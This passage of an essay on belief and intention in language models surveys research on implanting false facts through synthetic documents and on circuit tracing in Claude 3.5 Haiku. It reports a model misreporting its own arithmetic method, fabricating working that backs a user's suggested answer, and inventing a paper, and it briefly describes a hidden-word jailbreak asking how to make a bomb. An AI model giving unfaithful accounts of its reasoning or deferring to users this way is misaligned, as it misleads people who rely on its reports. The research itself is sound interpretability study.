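That difference may not amount to disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined one of the stricter probes and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web pages do, but a person can completely believe a fact they find surprising.

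### How the other methods failed

Prompted models did well on related tasks and on the ordinary probe, but they stopped asserting the fact when challenged. With a system prompt saying they had just learned something false, a model given the false Kansas result in its prompt answered that voters had defeated the amendment, while the model trained on documents answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

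This contrast is a reason not to treat an ordinary truth probe as a belief detector. The probe classified the prompted fact as true even though the model would drop it on request, which looks more like accepting a statement than believing it. The implanted facts also don't settle whether a probe detects truth or expert opinion, because the cake documents attribute the temperature to professional bakers and so change what the model has learned about both the correct temperature and what experts recommend.

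AlphaEdit did poorly on every measure. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into short edits, such as changing the best baking temperature from 350°F to 450°F. Edits with too little context didn't connect to the others, and those with too much tied the new answer to the surrounding words instead of the subject. Making more edits didn't help. The edited model often got one consequence of a fact right, but its answers didn't form a coherent set.

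### Believing or pretending

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model trained on synthetic documents might still be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues have some good evidence against this. A model told to pretend that a fact was true answered ordinary questions much like a model that believed it, but did badly when told to scrutinize its reasoning. It also tended to stop pretending when a false answer would cause harm, whereas models trained on documents more often stuck to subtle falsehoods and false past events.

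In the most informative comparison, researchers trained models on conversations in which the models were told to pretend that a false claim was true. The models stopped giving the false answers once the researchers removed the instruction, so this training had a different effect from training on documents that took the claim for granted.

Even so, training can lead a model to accept a claim that a careful reader of the same documents would reject. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-397B on documents reporting that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 meters. Each document began and ended with warnings that the story was false. Across six such claims, training raised the rate at which the model answered as if the claim were true from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. When the same documents were put in the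 prompt instead, the rate was only 15.3%. When the documents negated the claim directly, for example by saying that Sheeran "did not win", the rates after training were 0% and 7% for the two claims tested.

Someone who took the intentional stance would expect a model that understood the warnings to reject the story. A plausible design-stance explanation is that training makes the model more likely to produce the wording of every sentence, including those that assert the victory. People also form beliefs irrationally, so the result could still be a belief. But it does show that imagining a sensible reader is a poor way to predict what a model will learn from a text.

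### What happens to neighboring beliefs

The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests how one falsehood affects other beliefs. It implanted three egregious facts in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters: the cake recipe, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and the claim that the results of calculations depend on where you are. It then used truth probes to estimate the probability each model gave to each fact, to 20 statements that fact made more likely, and to the negations of those statements. The table gives the average changes in these probabilities, in percentage points.

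| Implanted fact | Model | The fact itself | Likely consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 3B | +53 | +27 | −6 |
| Cake recipe | 8B | +38 | −2 | −5 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +9 | −6 | −3 |
| Variable mathematics | 3B | +21 | +10 | −22 |
| Variable mathematics | 8B | +54 | +16 | −26 |

In the smaller model, each fact raised the probabilities of its consequences, but the probabilities of control statements, such as "sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins", also changed. In the larger model, the controls mostly stayed the same, but only the mathematical claim clearly raised the probabilities of its consequences. Probabilities near 0 or 1 were no more stable than the rest. The consequences that had been least probable rose most.

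The last two columns also allow a check on coherence. Someone who becomes 27 points more confident in a set of statements should become 27 points less confident in their negations. After the 3B model learned the cake recipe, its probabilities for the statements rose by 27 points, but its probabilities for the negations fell by only 6. These changes don't fit together as a rational believer's would, though some of the mismatch could be error in the probe, which the experimenter trained on the meanings of Spanish words.

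The training also made the models worse at separating truth from falsehood in general. In the 8B model, the gap between the average probabilities for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods was 88 points before training. It fell to 78 after the cake documents, 73 after the dwarf planet and 67 after the mathematical claim. Training on airline bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap almost unchanged. But training on genuine mathematics problems reduced it to 75, more than the cake documents did, so false content in the training data can't be the only cause.

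### From facts to actions

Slocum and colleagues' models used implanted facts in practical tasks, but *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reported less success. It compared two kinds of training. Training on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views changed a model's answers to political questions, had smaller effects on more distant topics, and changed its behavior on a task measuring gender bias. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the model's attitude on directly related questions but not its behavior on practical tasks.

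This might mean that the implanted facts were shallow. But it could also be because a belief affects actions only when combined with a relevant desire. A model trying to complete code for an oven needs a temperature, so it has a reason to use the implanted figure. Learning about factory farms affects what someone buys only if they also care about animals. Training on opinions may supply the preference as well as the information, so we should expect it to affect actions more readily.

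A third possible explanation is the format of the training data, since the first group of models learned from conversations and the second from documents. In experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, *From Style to Facts* found that knowledge generalized much better from questions and answers than from articles. Teaching models the same facts and the same opinions in both formats would separate these explanations.

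### Can one belief change by itself?

Unlike the comparison of Networks A and B, these experiments show what else changes when a single network learns a new fact. One reading is that these side effects count against attributing a belief to the model. If teaching a model about cakes also changes what it says about sloths, it is hard to say that the model has gained one separate belief. The opposite reading is that the change should spread, because a model that recited the new temperature but wrote code for the old one would hardly believe what it said.

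Both readings are right, but they apply to different statements. When the changes extend to statements that follow from a fact, that is evidence that the model believes it. Changes to unrelated statements are evidence against separate beliefs. The amount of change alone is weak evidence either way. AlphaEdit makes the most contained alteration to the weights, and the models it edited showed the least convincing signs of belief. The mathematical falsehood did the most damage to the 8B model's sense of truth, but someone who thought that arithmetic varied from place to place might reasonably doubt many other things. Believing the cake recipe gives no such reason to become less sure who wrote *The Hunger Games*.

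Other models also show signs of unwanted change. Without precautions, Slocum and colleagues' models brought up implanted facts in unrelated conversations. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training Qwen3-8B on documents about one false fact made it worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist. But the same kind of model still registered other false statements as false in its activations, and failed to do so only for the fact in its training, so the change there was fairly specific.

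These results count against the strongest version of Ramsey and colleagues' argument, according to which it makes no sense to pick out one stored fact in a network. Training on documents adjusts weights in many places, but its main effects can center on one fact and its consequences. This supports Egan's reply that a belief can have distinct effects even if no separate part of the network stores it.

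There is less evidence on removing a belief than on replacing or adding one. When Henry forgets where he left his keys, he loses a belief without gaining another. The experiments replaced one answer with another or added a new one, and Qwen could still recall the usual baking temperature after learning the false one. A test closer to Henry's case would remove a model's knowledge of the baking temperature and check whether it could still explain how to bake a cake.

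## What circuit tracing found about planning, arithmetic and invented answers

Editing a fact shows what a model does with new information, but not the steps it takes between a question and an answer. Researchers use circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas experiment, to look for those steps. In the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model writes a rhyme, adds two numbers and responds to questions about people it may know nothing about. In mental terms, we might say that the model intends to end a line with "rabbit", that it carried the one, or that it believes it knows the answer, but the circuits support some of these descriptions much better than others.

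### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, which has four main steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a "cross-layer transcoder". Only a few of its features are active at each token, on average 235 of the 30 million in the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
2. Run a prompt through the resulting "replacement model". Its results differ somewhat from the original's, so the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns.
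3. Draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output, and remove the parts that matter little.
4. Suppress or activate some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

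A feature's total input is the sum of these influences. If a feature with an activation of 3 has a connection of strength 0.5 to another, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. If everything else contributes another 0.5, the first feature supplies three-quarters of the input. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behavior. They then group similar features by hand.

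The last step is necessary because two systems can produce the same result in different ways. The replacement model is also far from perfect. Without error nodes, the replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time on prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph, they found that features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. They had expected the model to write the line one word at a time and choose a rhyme only at the end.

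To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model rewrote the line so that it ended naturally in "habit". When they instead activated features for "green", taken from another poem, the model became more likely to end the line with "green". This change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which lead up to phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to fit "habit".

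In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the replacement model has no features for some of the words the original model plans.

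Someone who took the intentional stance could have predicted the planning, because a poet who wants a line to rhyme and make sense ought to think of the rhyme early. Lindsey and colleagues, who knew how developers train the model, expected improvisation. This success for the intentional stance is modest, partly because the design stance doesn't require improvisation, since a model that has to predict every word of a poem benefits from anticipating the rhyme, and partly because the researchers didn't formally record their expectations beforehand.

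### Does a planned word count as an intention?

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, assessed language models against five features that philosophers associate with intention. The examples below come from the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode, where he explains these features. The last column gives his conclusions as Friedman and Duede report them in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*.

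| Feature of intention | Human example | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function: it makes the world fit its content | Intending to put beer in the fridge, rather than believing that there is some there | Plausibly present |
| Reach into the future | Intending to retire in your sixties | Present over at least ten tokens |
| Abstraction | Intending to get a well-paid job without having a particular one in mind | Present |
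| Commitment | Deciding to eat the chocolate cake, and no longer weighing it against a diet | Doubtful |
| A role in planning | Ruling out a flight because you intend to meet a friend for lunch | Partly present |

Williams considered two kinds of internal state: features that promote a particular output, such as "rabbit", and "function vectors", which represent a task a model has picked up from examples. For instance, a model given "rich, poor, young, old" and then "up" can answer "down", and researchers can calculate a vector from its attention heads that induces it to perform the same task. In the abstract of his paper, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, he describes the result as mixed, with many similarities to human intentions and some important differences.

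He doubts that a model commits to a word in the way an intention requires. An intention is supposed to settle the choice, but a word the model didn't choose can still influence what it writes. In Friedman and Duede's example, a model that has chosen "hat" as its rhyme often writes a line that would also suit "cat".

Friedman and Duede reply that people do this too. We know that plans can fail, so we often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves a good Plan B open. Someone who firmly intends to take the train may still choose a hotel near the airport. So the influence of an alternative doesn't rule out an intention.

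The experiment doesn't settle whether the model had committed to "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to "habit". We would expect this if "habit" were a fallback, but also if the two words were competing and the researchers had removed the stronger one. A better test would make "habit" slightly more attractive halfway through the line. If the model were committed to "rabbit", it would usually keep going, but if the two words were still competing, it might switch.

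Commitment also involves stability, since people don't usually reconsider an intention without a good reason. A planned word is stable in a rather trivial way. The activations a language model computes at the line break stay fixed while it writes the rest of the line, so keeping the plan doesn't require the model to resist reconsidering it.

The injected words are perhaps the strongest evidence against a full intention. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so a poet who had planned to end the line with it for the rhyme would notice the mistake and drop it. The model instead wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" and lost the rhyme. The injection may just have been too strong to overcome, but the result shows that a planned word can control the line even when it doesn't serve the rhyme, which is normally the reason the model plans.

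In another case from the study, the model didn't plan one word ahead. A user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled. The model wrote the word correctly, but the graph showed separate features for the letters and no sign that the model had combined them beforehand. The model began to answer and refused only in its second sentence. Someone who assumed that it knew which word it was about to write would have expected it to refuse at once.

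### Adding 36 and 59

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by starting with the last digits. Six and nine make 15, so they write down 5 and carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gets 95, but not in this way. The graph shows several calculations happening in parallel:

- In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- In another, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

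The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The model gets the tens digit from its estimate of the sum, so it doesn't have to carry a 1. Another calculation, of intermediate precision, helps narrow down the answer.

The feature that responds to "6 + 9" works like an entry in a table of memorized sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs such entries because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. A single feature that recognized every sum equal to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs in different pairs, so at least one of them would also activate the feature, even though they equal 4 and 6. The model therefore has to recognize particular pairs of digits first and then combine the pairs that have the same result.

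Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the features for each number's last digit:

| Suppressed features | Answer | Answer expected if the remaining digit were added to itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | – |
| Number ends in 6 | 98 | 98, because 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Number ends in 9 | 91 | 92, because 6 + 6 = 12 |

Both changes altered the last digit but not the tens digit, which supports the claim that the model works out the two separately. The 91 is a reason for caution about the details. Inside the model, suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit calculation.

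The model also uses this circuit outside arithmetic problems. The "6 + 9" feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the model gave the year as 1998, which a memorized list of sums or citations would not explain.

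Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons and described a "bag of heuristics", in which many rough rules each favor some answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent numbers and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, like the hands of several clocks. Ameisen and colleagues consider both accounts broadly consistent with their own results, although some of the features they found, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit the clock description.

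### What the model says it did

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described a method it didn't use.

Using belief-desire attribution, we can predict the answer 95, and the answers to thousands of other sums, by assuming that the model knows how to add and wants to answer correctly. We don't need to know anything about its features. But we would be wrong to also attribute the beliefs involved in the schoolbook method, such as a belief that there is a 1 to carry. We would also be wrong to assume that a model that wants to be honest can tell us how it calculates.

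This doesn't refute Dennett, because his procedure predicts what a system will do, not how it does it. It is a bigger problem for a representationalist who takes the model's explanation as evidence of its inner states. The design stance accounts for the explanation better. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. People who write about addition mostly describe carrying, so we should expect the model to describe it too.

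Despite one wrong report, a model's other statements about itself may still be connected to what happens inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published later in 2025, describes experiments in which researchers added the representation of a known concept to a model's activations. In some conditions, models detected the addition and correctly named the concept. A model may therefore be able to report which concept is active but not the steps of a calculation.

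Mental vocabulary works better in another case from the study. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it couldn't do directly. The user claimed to have worked out that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had worked backward by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. When the problem required only the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, a wrong suggestion didn't change its final answer.

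Lindsey and colleagues call the cosine case motivated reasoning. Someone could have predicted both results by attributing to the model a desire to agree with the user and knowing that it couldn't calculate the cosine, but not by relying on its written working.

### Familiar names and invented answers

Kalai and colleagues explained why training can reward guessing, but not why a particular chatbot guesses on one question and declines to answer another. Lindsey and colleagues studied this by asking a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asking the same about "Michael Batkin", a name unfamiliar to the model. It answered "Basketball" for Jordan and replied that it was sorry but had no record of Batkin. When the prompt wasn't formatted as a conversation, it completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball".

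The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default, rather than searching for an answer and declining if it finds none. In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features is active unless something suppresses it. Any name also tends to activate features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the refusal. When a name is familiar, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and the model can respond.

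The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by unusually large amounts to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

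The circuit also suggested an explanation for a mistake the model made without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it couldn't name one. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer about him too.

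These findings build on work by Ferrando and colleagues, who identified features for known and unknown people and things and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues added that the model refuses by default, and that recognizing the person or thing suppresses this refusal.

### Does the model believe that it knows?

We can use the circuit to predict which questions will lead a model to invent an answer. If a model can't answer either of two questions, it should be more likely to invent an answer to the one about a familiar name. We should therefore expect more inventions about minor details of famous people's lives than about complete strangers. Saying that the model named a paper because it believed it knew one is a reasonable description of what happened, but we couldn't have used it to predict this pattern. Outside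 the interventions, the only evidence for the prediction is a single comparison between two researchers, so it still needs testing.

The circuit could also cause the opposite mistake. Refusal is the default, so anything that prevents recognition could make the model decline a question it has the information to answer.

Someone taking the intentional stance could have guessed some of this, since people also feel they should know things about a familiar name. But the guess would have required assuming that the model shares this weakness. Assuming that it believes what it ought to believe would not have been enough, because a model with no information about Karpathy's papers ought to believe that it can't name one.

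The two descriptions of the Karpathy case are compatible, because the circuit may be how the model comes to act as if it knows the answer. They would conflict if the circuit controlled only whether the model refuses. A belief that it knows the answer should also affect how confident the model says it is, whether it agrees to check and how it reacts to a correction. If suppressing the "known answer" features changed all of these, it would be reasonable to say that the features carry the model's belief about what it knows. If only the refusal changed, it would be more accurate to say that the model recognized the name. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge.

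Later research shows that a model can also say "I don't know" for other reasons. In an August 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, or when told it was a graduate student, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3. The researchers used attribution graphs to propose part of a circuit for this behavior. The model had the knowledge and still denied it, so "I don't know" doesn't always reflect missing knowledge, as a simple reading of the Batkin case might suggest. The reply is easy to predict from the intentional stance, because anyone who knew that the model was playing a small child would expect it.

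### What mechanisms show about understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings from inside language models count against the view that the models rely only on superficial statistics. They describe understanding as a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge even when a user asked about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.
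- Understanding the state of the world connects these concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorized facts with a circuit that connects them.

The addition circuit partly reaches the third level. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so a model that combines a small table of last-digit sums with an estimate of the total has much less to memorize. It can also use the same table to work out the date of a journal. Yet Ameisen and colleagues describe a collection of rough methods rather than one coherent procedure, and almost none of these methods represents the full answer until the last few layers.

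Beckmann and Queloz think that such "parallel mechanisms" make a model's understanding radically different from a person's. Lindsey and colleagues found them in almost every prompt they studied. In the question about Jordan, for example, features for Jordan promoted "basketball", but the word "sport" also activated a separate path that would have favored any sport. A correct answer may therefore depend less on the relevant fact than it seems to. If we ask which belief led a language model to its conclusion, as we did with Inspector Clouseau, the answer may be that several routes contributed by different amounts.

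The addition circuit shows that the model's method differs from its own description of that method. It is less certain that the model adds differently from people. We know how schools teach addition and how adults describe doing it, but nobody has traced a person's mental arithmetic in comparable detail. People, too, may combine an estimate with a memorized last digit without noticing.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that researchers should stop asking the yes-or-no question of whether models understand, and develop concepts that fit the models better. In the rhyme case, "planned word" is a good candidate for such a concept. It describes what Lindsey and colleagues found and lets researchers correctly predict what happens when someone changes that word, without implying the commitment that "intention" does.

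### How much of a model the graphs explain

The method worked well on about a quarter of prompts, and the published cases come from those. Even in these cases, Lindsey and colleagues believe they have found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Many of the failures involve attention. Because the method copies the original model's attention patterns, a graph can show which information moved from one word to another but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues asked what year the Second World War ended and offered three choices, the model correctly answered "(B)", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model had selected that option. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software that a user had typed in a garbled mixture of capital and small letters. Almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes,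 so the researchers couldn't tell why it refused.

The standard graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can be important. The researchers found the familiar-name circuit only by comparing a question about a known person with one about an unknown person. The graph for the question about Jordan would not have shown the "can't answer" features, because recognizing his name had switched them off.

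Labels are another source of error. The researchers first thought the "6 + 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5, because of the text that tended to follow it. They could correct this by testing the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but no such complete test exists for features about refusal or honesty. Some labels are also too broad. Twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" had no feature in common, so what looks like one "say 'during'" feature is several more specific ones.

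Researchers also have choices in how they intervene. They usually change whole groups of features, try several ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect. In principle, the graphs predict how changing any one feature will affect any other. When Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions more systematically, the predictions were reasonably accurate for effects one layer later but much less accurate over many layers.

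## Do mechanistic explanations predict behavior on new inputs?

Circuit tracing lets researchers predict what will happen when they change a feature inside a model, but most people who need predictions want to know how the unmodified model will respond to a new input. Someone who knows how a model reaches its correct answers may be able to predict when it will fail. A few studies have now scored forecasts of this kind.

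### Checking whether the model took a known step

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had answered a question correctly, without using the right answer. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether a price falls within a range, such as whether $6 is between $4 and $7. Earlier research had found that a language model can solve this with two checks, one against each limit, and answer "yes" only if the price passes both. Huang and colleagues tested whether the model was still making these checks on unfamiliar prompts:

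1. On ordinary prompts, find the part of the activations that holds the result of each check.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy that part of its activations.
3. Paste the copy into runs on several other prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the answers come out as they should if the copied part really holds the result of the check.

Suppose the new prompt asks whether £9 is between £5 and £8, and the model answers "no". If it answered "no" because £9 failed the check against the upper limit, copying the result of that check into the model's processing of the $6 question should change the answer there from "yes" to "no". If the answer stays "yes", the model probably reached its "no" another way, and the method assigns a lower probability to that "no" being correct.

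Huang and colleagues scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. They tested a probe that uses the activations at the end of the prompt and does not require knowing how the model compares prices. On ordinary prompts in dollars, the probe scored 0.96 and the mechanistic check scored 0.91. But when the researchers changed the currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.63 and the mechanistic check only to 0.86.

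The other four tasks were to pick out the name that occurs only once in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. The researchers changed each task's prompts in two ways, such as adding typing errors or switching languages. The mechanistic check scored best on eight of the ten changed versions and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

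In the task about cities, the prompt gave two examples before the question. When both were cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy on cities elsewhere fell to 72%, from 90% with ordinary examples. The model's confidence was a good guide to whether its answer was right when the examples came from Vietnam (0.93), but a much poorer one when they came from Suriname (0.74). The mechanistic check scored 0.93 in both cases. It had no such advantage over confidence on ordinary exam questions, where researchers know something about how a model selects an option but not how it works out a point of law or algebra.

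This method predicts whether an answer is correct, not which answer will appear. It also requires running the model on the new prompt, so it is closer to checking an answer than predicting one. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, far more than the model normally gets wrong. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones, and the model is right 91% of the time, as it was after the change of currency. In 1,000 answers, the check would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones but also 182 right ones. The flags would still be useful, since 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with about 2% of the rest.

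### Patterns that predict a rule without causing it

A forecast can also succeed when it relies on something that doesn't produce the behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 tiny networks to classify strings of parentheses. In training, every string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The two rules disagree only about strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, and the training data included none of these.

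The researchers tried to predict which rule each network would follow on the new strings by examining its attention heads on ordinary ones. They looked for heads that distinguished positions where the string up to that point had more closing parentheses than opening ones, since a network that checks nesting might track this. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head.

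Li and colleagues then disabled the attention patterns. For one type of head, this made networks follow the nesting rule less, as expected if the head helped to apply it, but for the other, more common type, it made them follow the rule more. The more common heads were a good sign that a network had learned the rule, but they interfered with it on the new strings. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, disabling the predictive heads had almost no effect.

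Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they judge a description by how well it predicts and don't require it to identify the causes. Interpretationists judge belief attributions in much the same way. A pattern found inside a network can therefore be useful for prediction without being a mechanistic account, and researchers who discard it because it fails a causal test may lose a good predictor.

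The experiment also allows a rare comparison between knowing a network's design and knowing its activations. The design information was the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. The table gives the AUC-ROC for predicting which networks would follow the nesting rule.

| Information used | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with new settings |
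|---|---|---|
| Design settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Whether the network has a head of this kind | 0.85 | 0.73 |

When the results for similar networks were known, a network's design predicted its behavior better than its attention heads did. When the combination of layers and weight decay was unfamiliar, the heads still helped with prediction, but the design was almost no help. The implications for large models are unclear, because developers don't train hundreds of copies of a chatbot for researchers to compare, and Li and colleagues expect single heads to matter less in larger networks.

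### One task, several mechanisms

A forecast based on a mechanism assumes that the model will use the same mechanism on the new input. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed a way to measure how far this is true. The method divides a task into kinds of problem and, for each kind, ranks the network's connections by the measured or estimated effect of disabling each one. If the rankings for two kinds are closely correlated, the model is probably solving both in the same way.

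Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using 64 kinds of problem defined by the number of digits in each number. The rankings fell into roughly five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number. A model could process these the same way, since order doesn't matter in addition. Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20% depending on whether the longer number came first.

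A change of circuit doesn't always predict failure. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not", adding parentheses never changes its value. Yet the model used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added them. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value, so a different circuit may be appropriate. Accuracy was much steadier on these expressions. A researcher therefore has to know what the task requires before predicting anything from a change of circuit. Sun also worked out each circuit from examples of the same kind of problem, and someone who has such examples with their answers could just measure the model's accuracy on them.

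More recent work suggests that models often change mechanism within one task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter but not what the model had to do. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested whether it also worked for related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked for the other variant. In 86 only one did, and in seven neither did.

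One task was to remember which object was in which box. Rai and colleagues used questions about the first object in the list to find a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. The circuit preserved 93% of the model's performance on those questions, measured by how strongly it preferred the right answer, but only 27% on questions about the eighth object. If we attributed beliefs to the model, we would describe it in the same way for all these questions, for example by saying that it believes the key is in box D. The intentional stance therefore gives one prediction where the mechanistic account may need several, but it doesn't let us predict that the eighth object might be harder.

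A circuit can score well on the usual test even if it combines more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit. The circuit they found preserved 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on boxes. But most of its connections came from two circuits found from the tasks separately, each of which was nearly useless for the other task.

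*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. When the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person in the story, it uses different circuits depending on which name came first. But *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes words related to cities when the model has to name a capital, whether the prompt gives examples or instructions. A forecast based on such a head might work better on new wordings than one based on a whole circuit.

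### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

Dennett advises that when a system malfunctions, we should stop assuming it is rational and look at how it works. We might therefore expect mechanistic accounts to work best when a model makes a mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same name-completion task in the smallest version of GPT-2. A typical prompt is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", and the right answer is "Sara".

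The researchers tested one circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand and others that automated methods had found. They replaced the contributions of everything outside each circuit with averages and recorded which of the two names came out ahead. The circuits agreed with the full model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong, so they gave the right answer on most of the model's errors. The handmade circuit still scored 0.956 out of 1 on the usual measure, which averages how strongly the model prefers the right name, because failing to reproduce the errors barely lowered the score.

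Zhang and colleagues considered several reasons for the gap:

- Errors may be too rare in the examples from which researchers find circuits. But when Gemma 2 answered difficult science questions, 38% of those examples were errors, and a circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.
- Errors may be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. This explained much of the gap on some science questions. On the name task it explained very little, since the handmade circuit matched 94.9% of equally close correct answers and 14.8% of errors.
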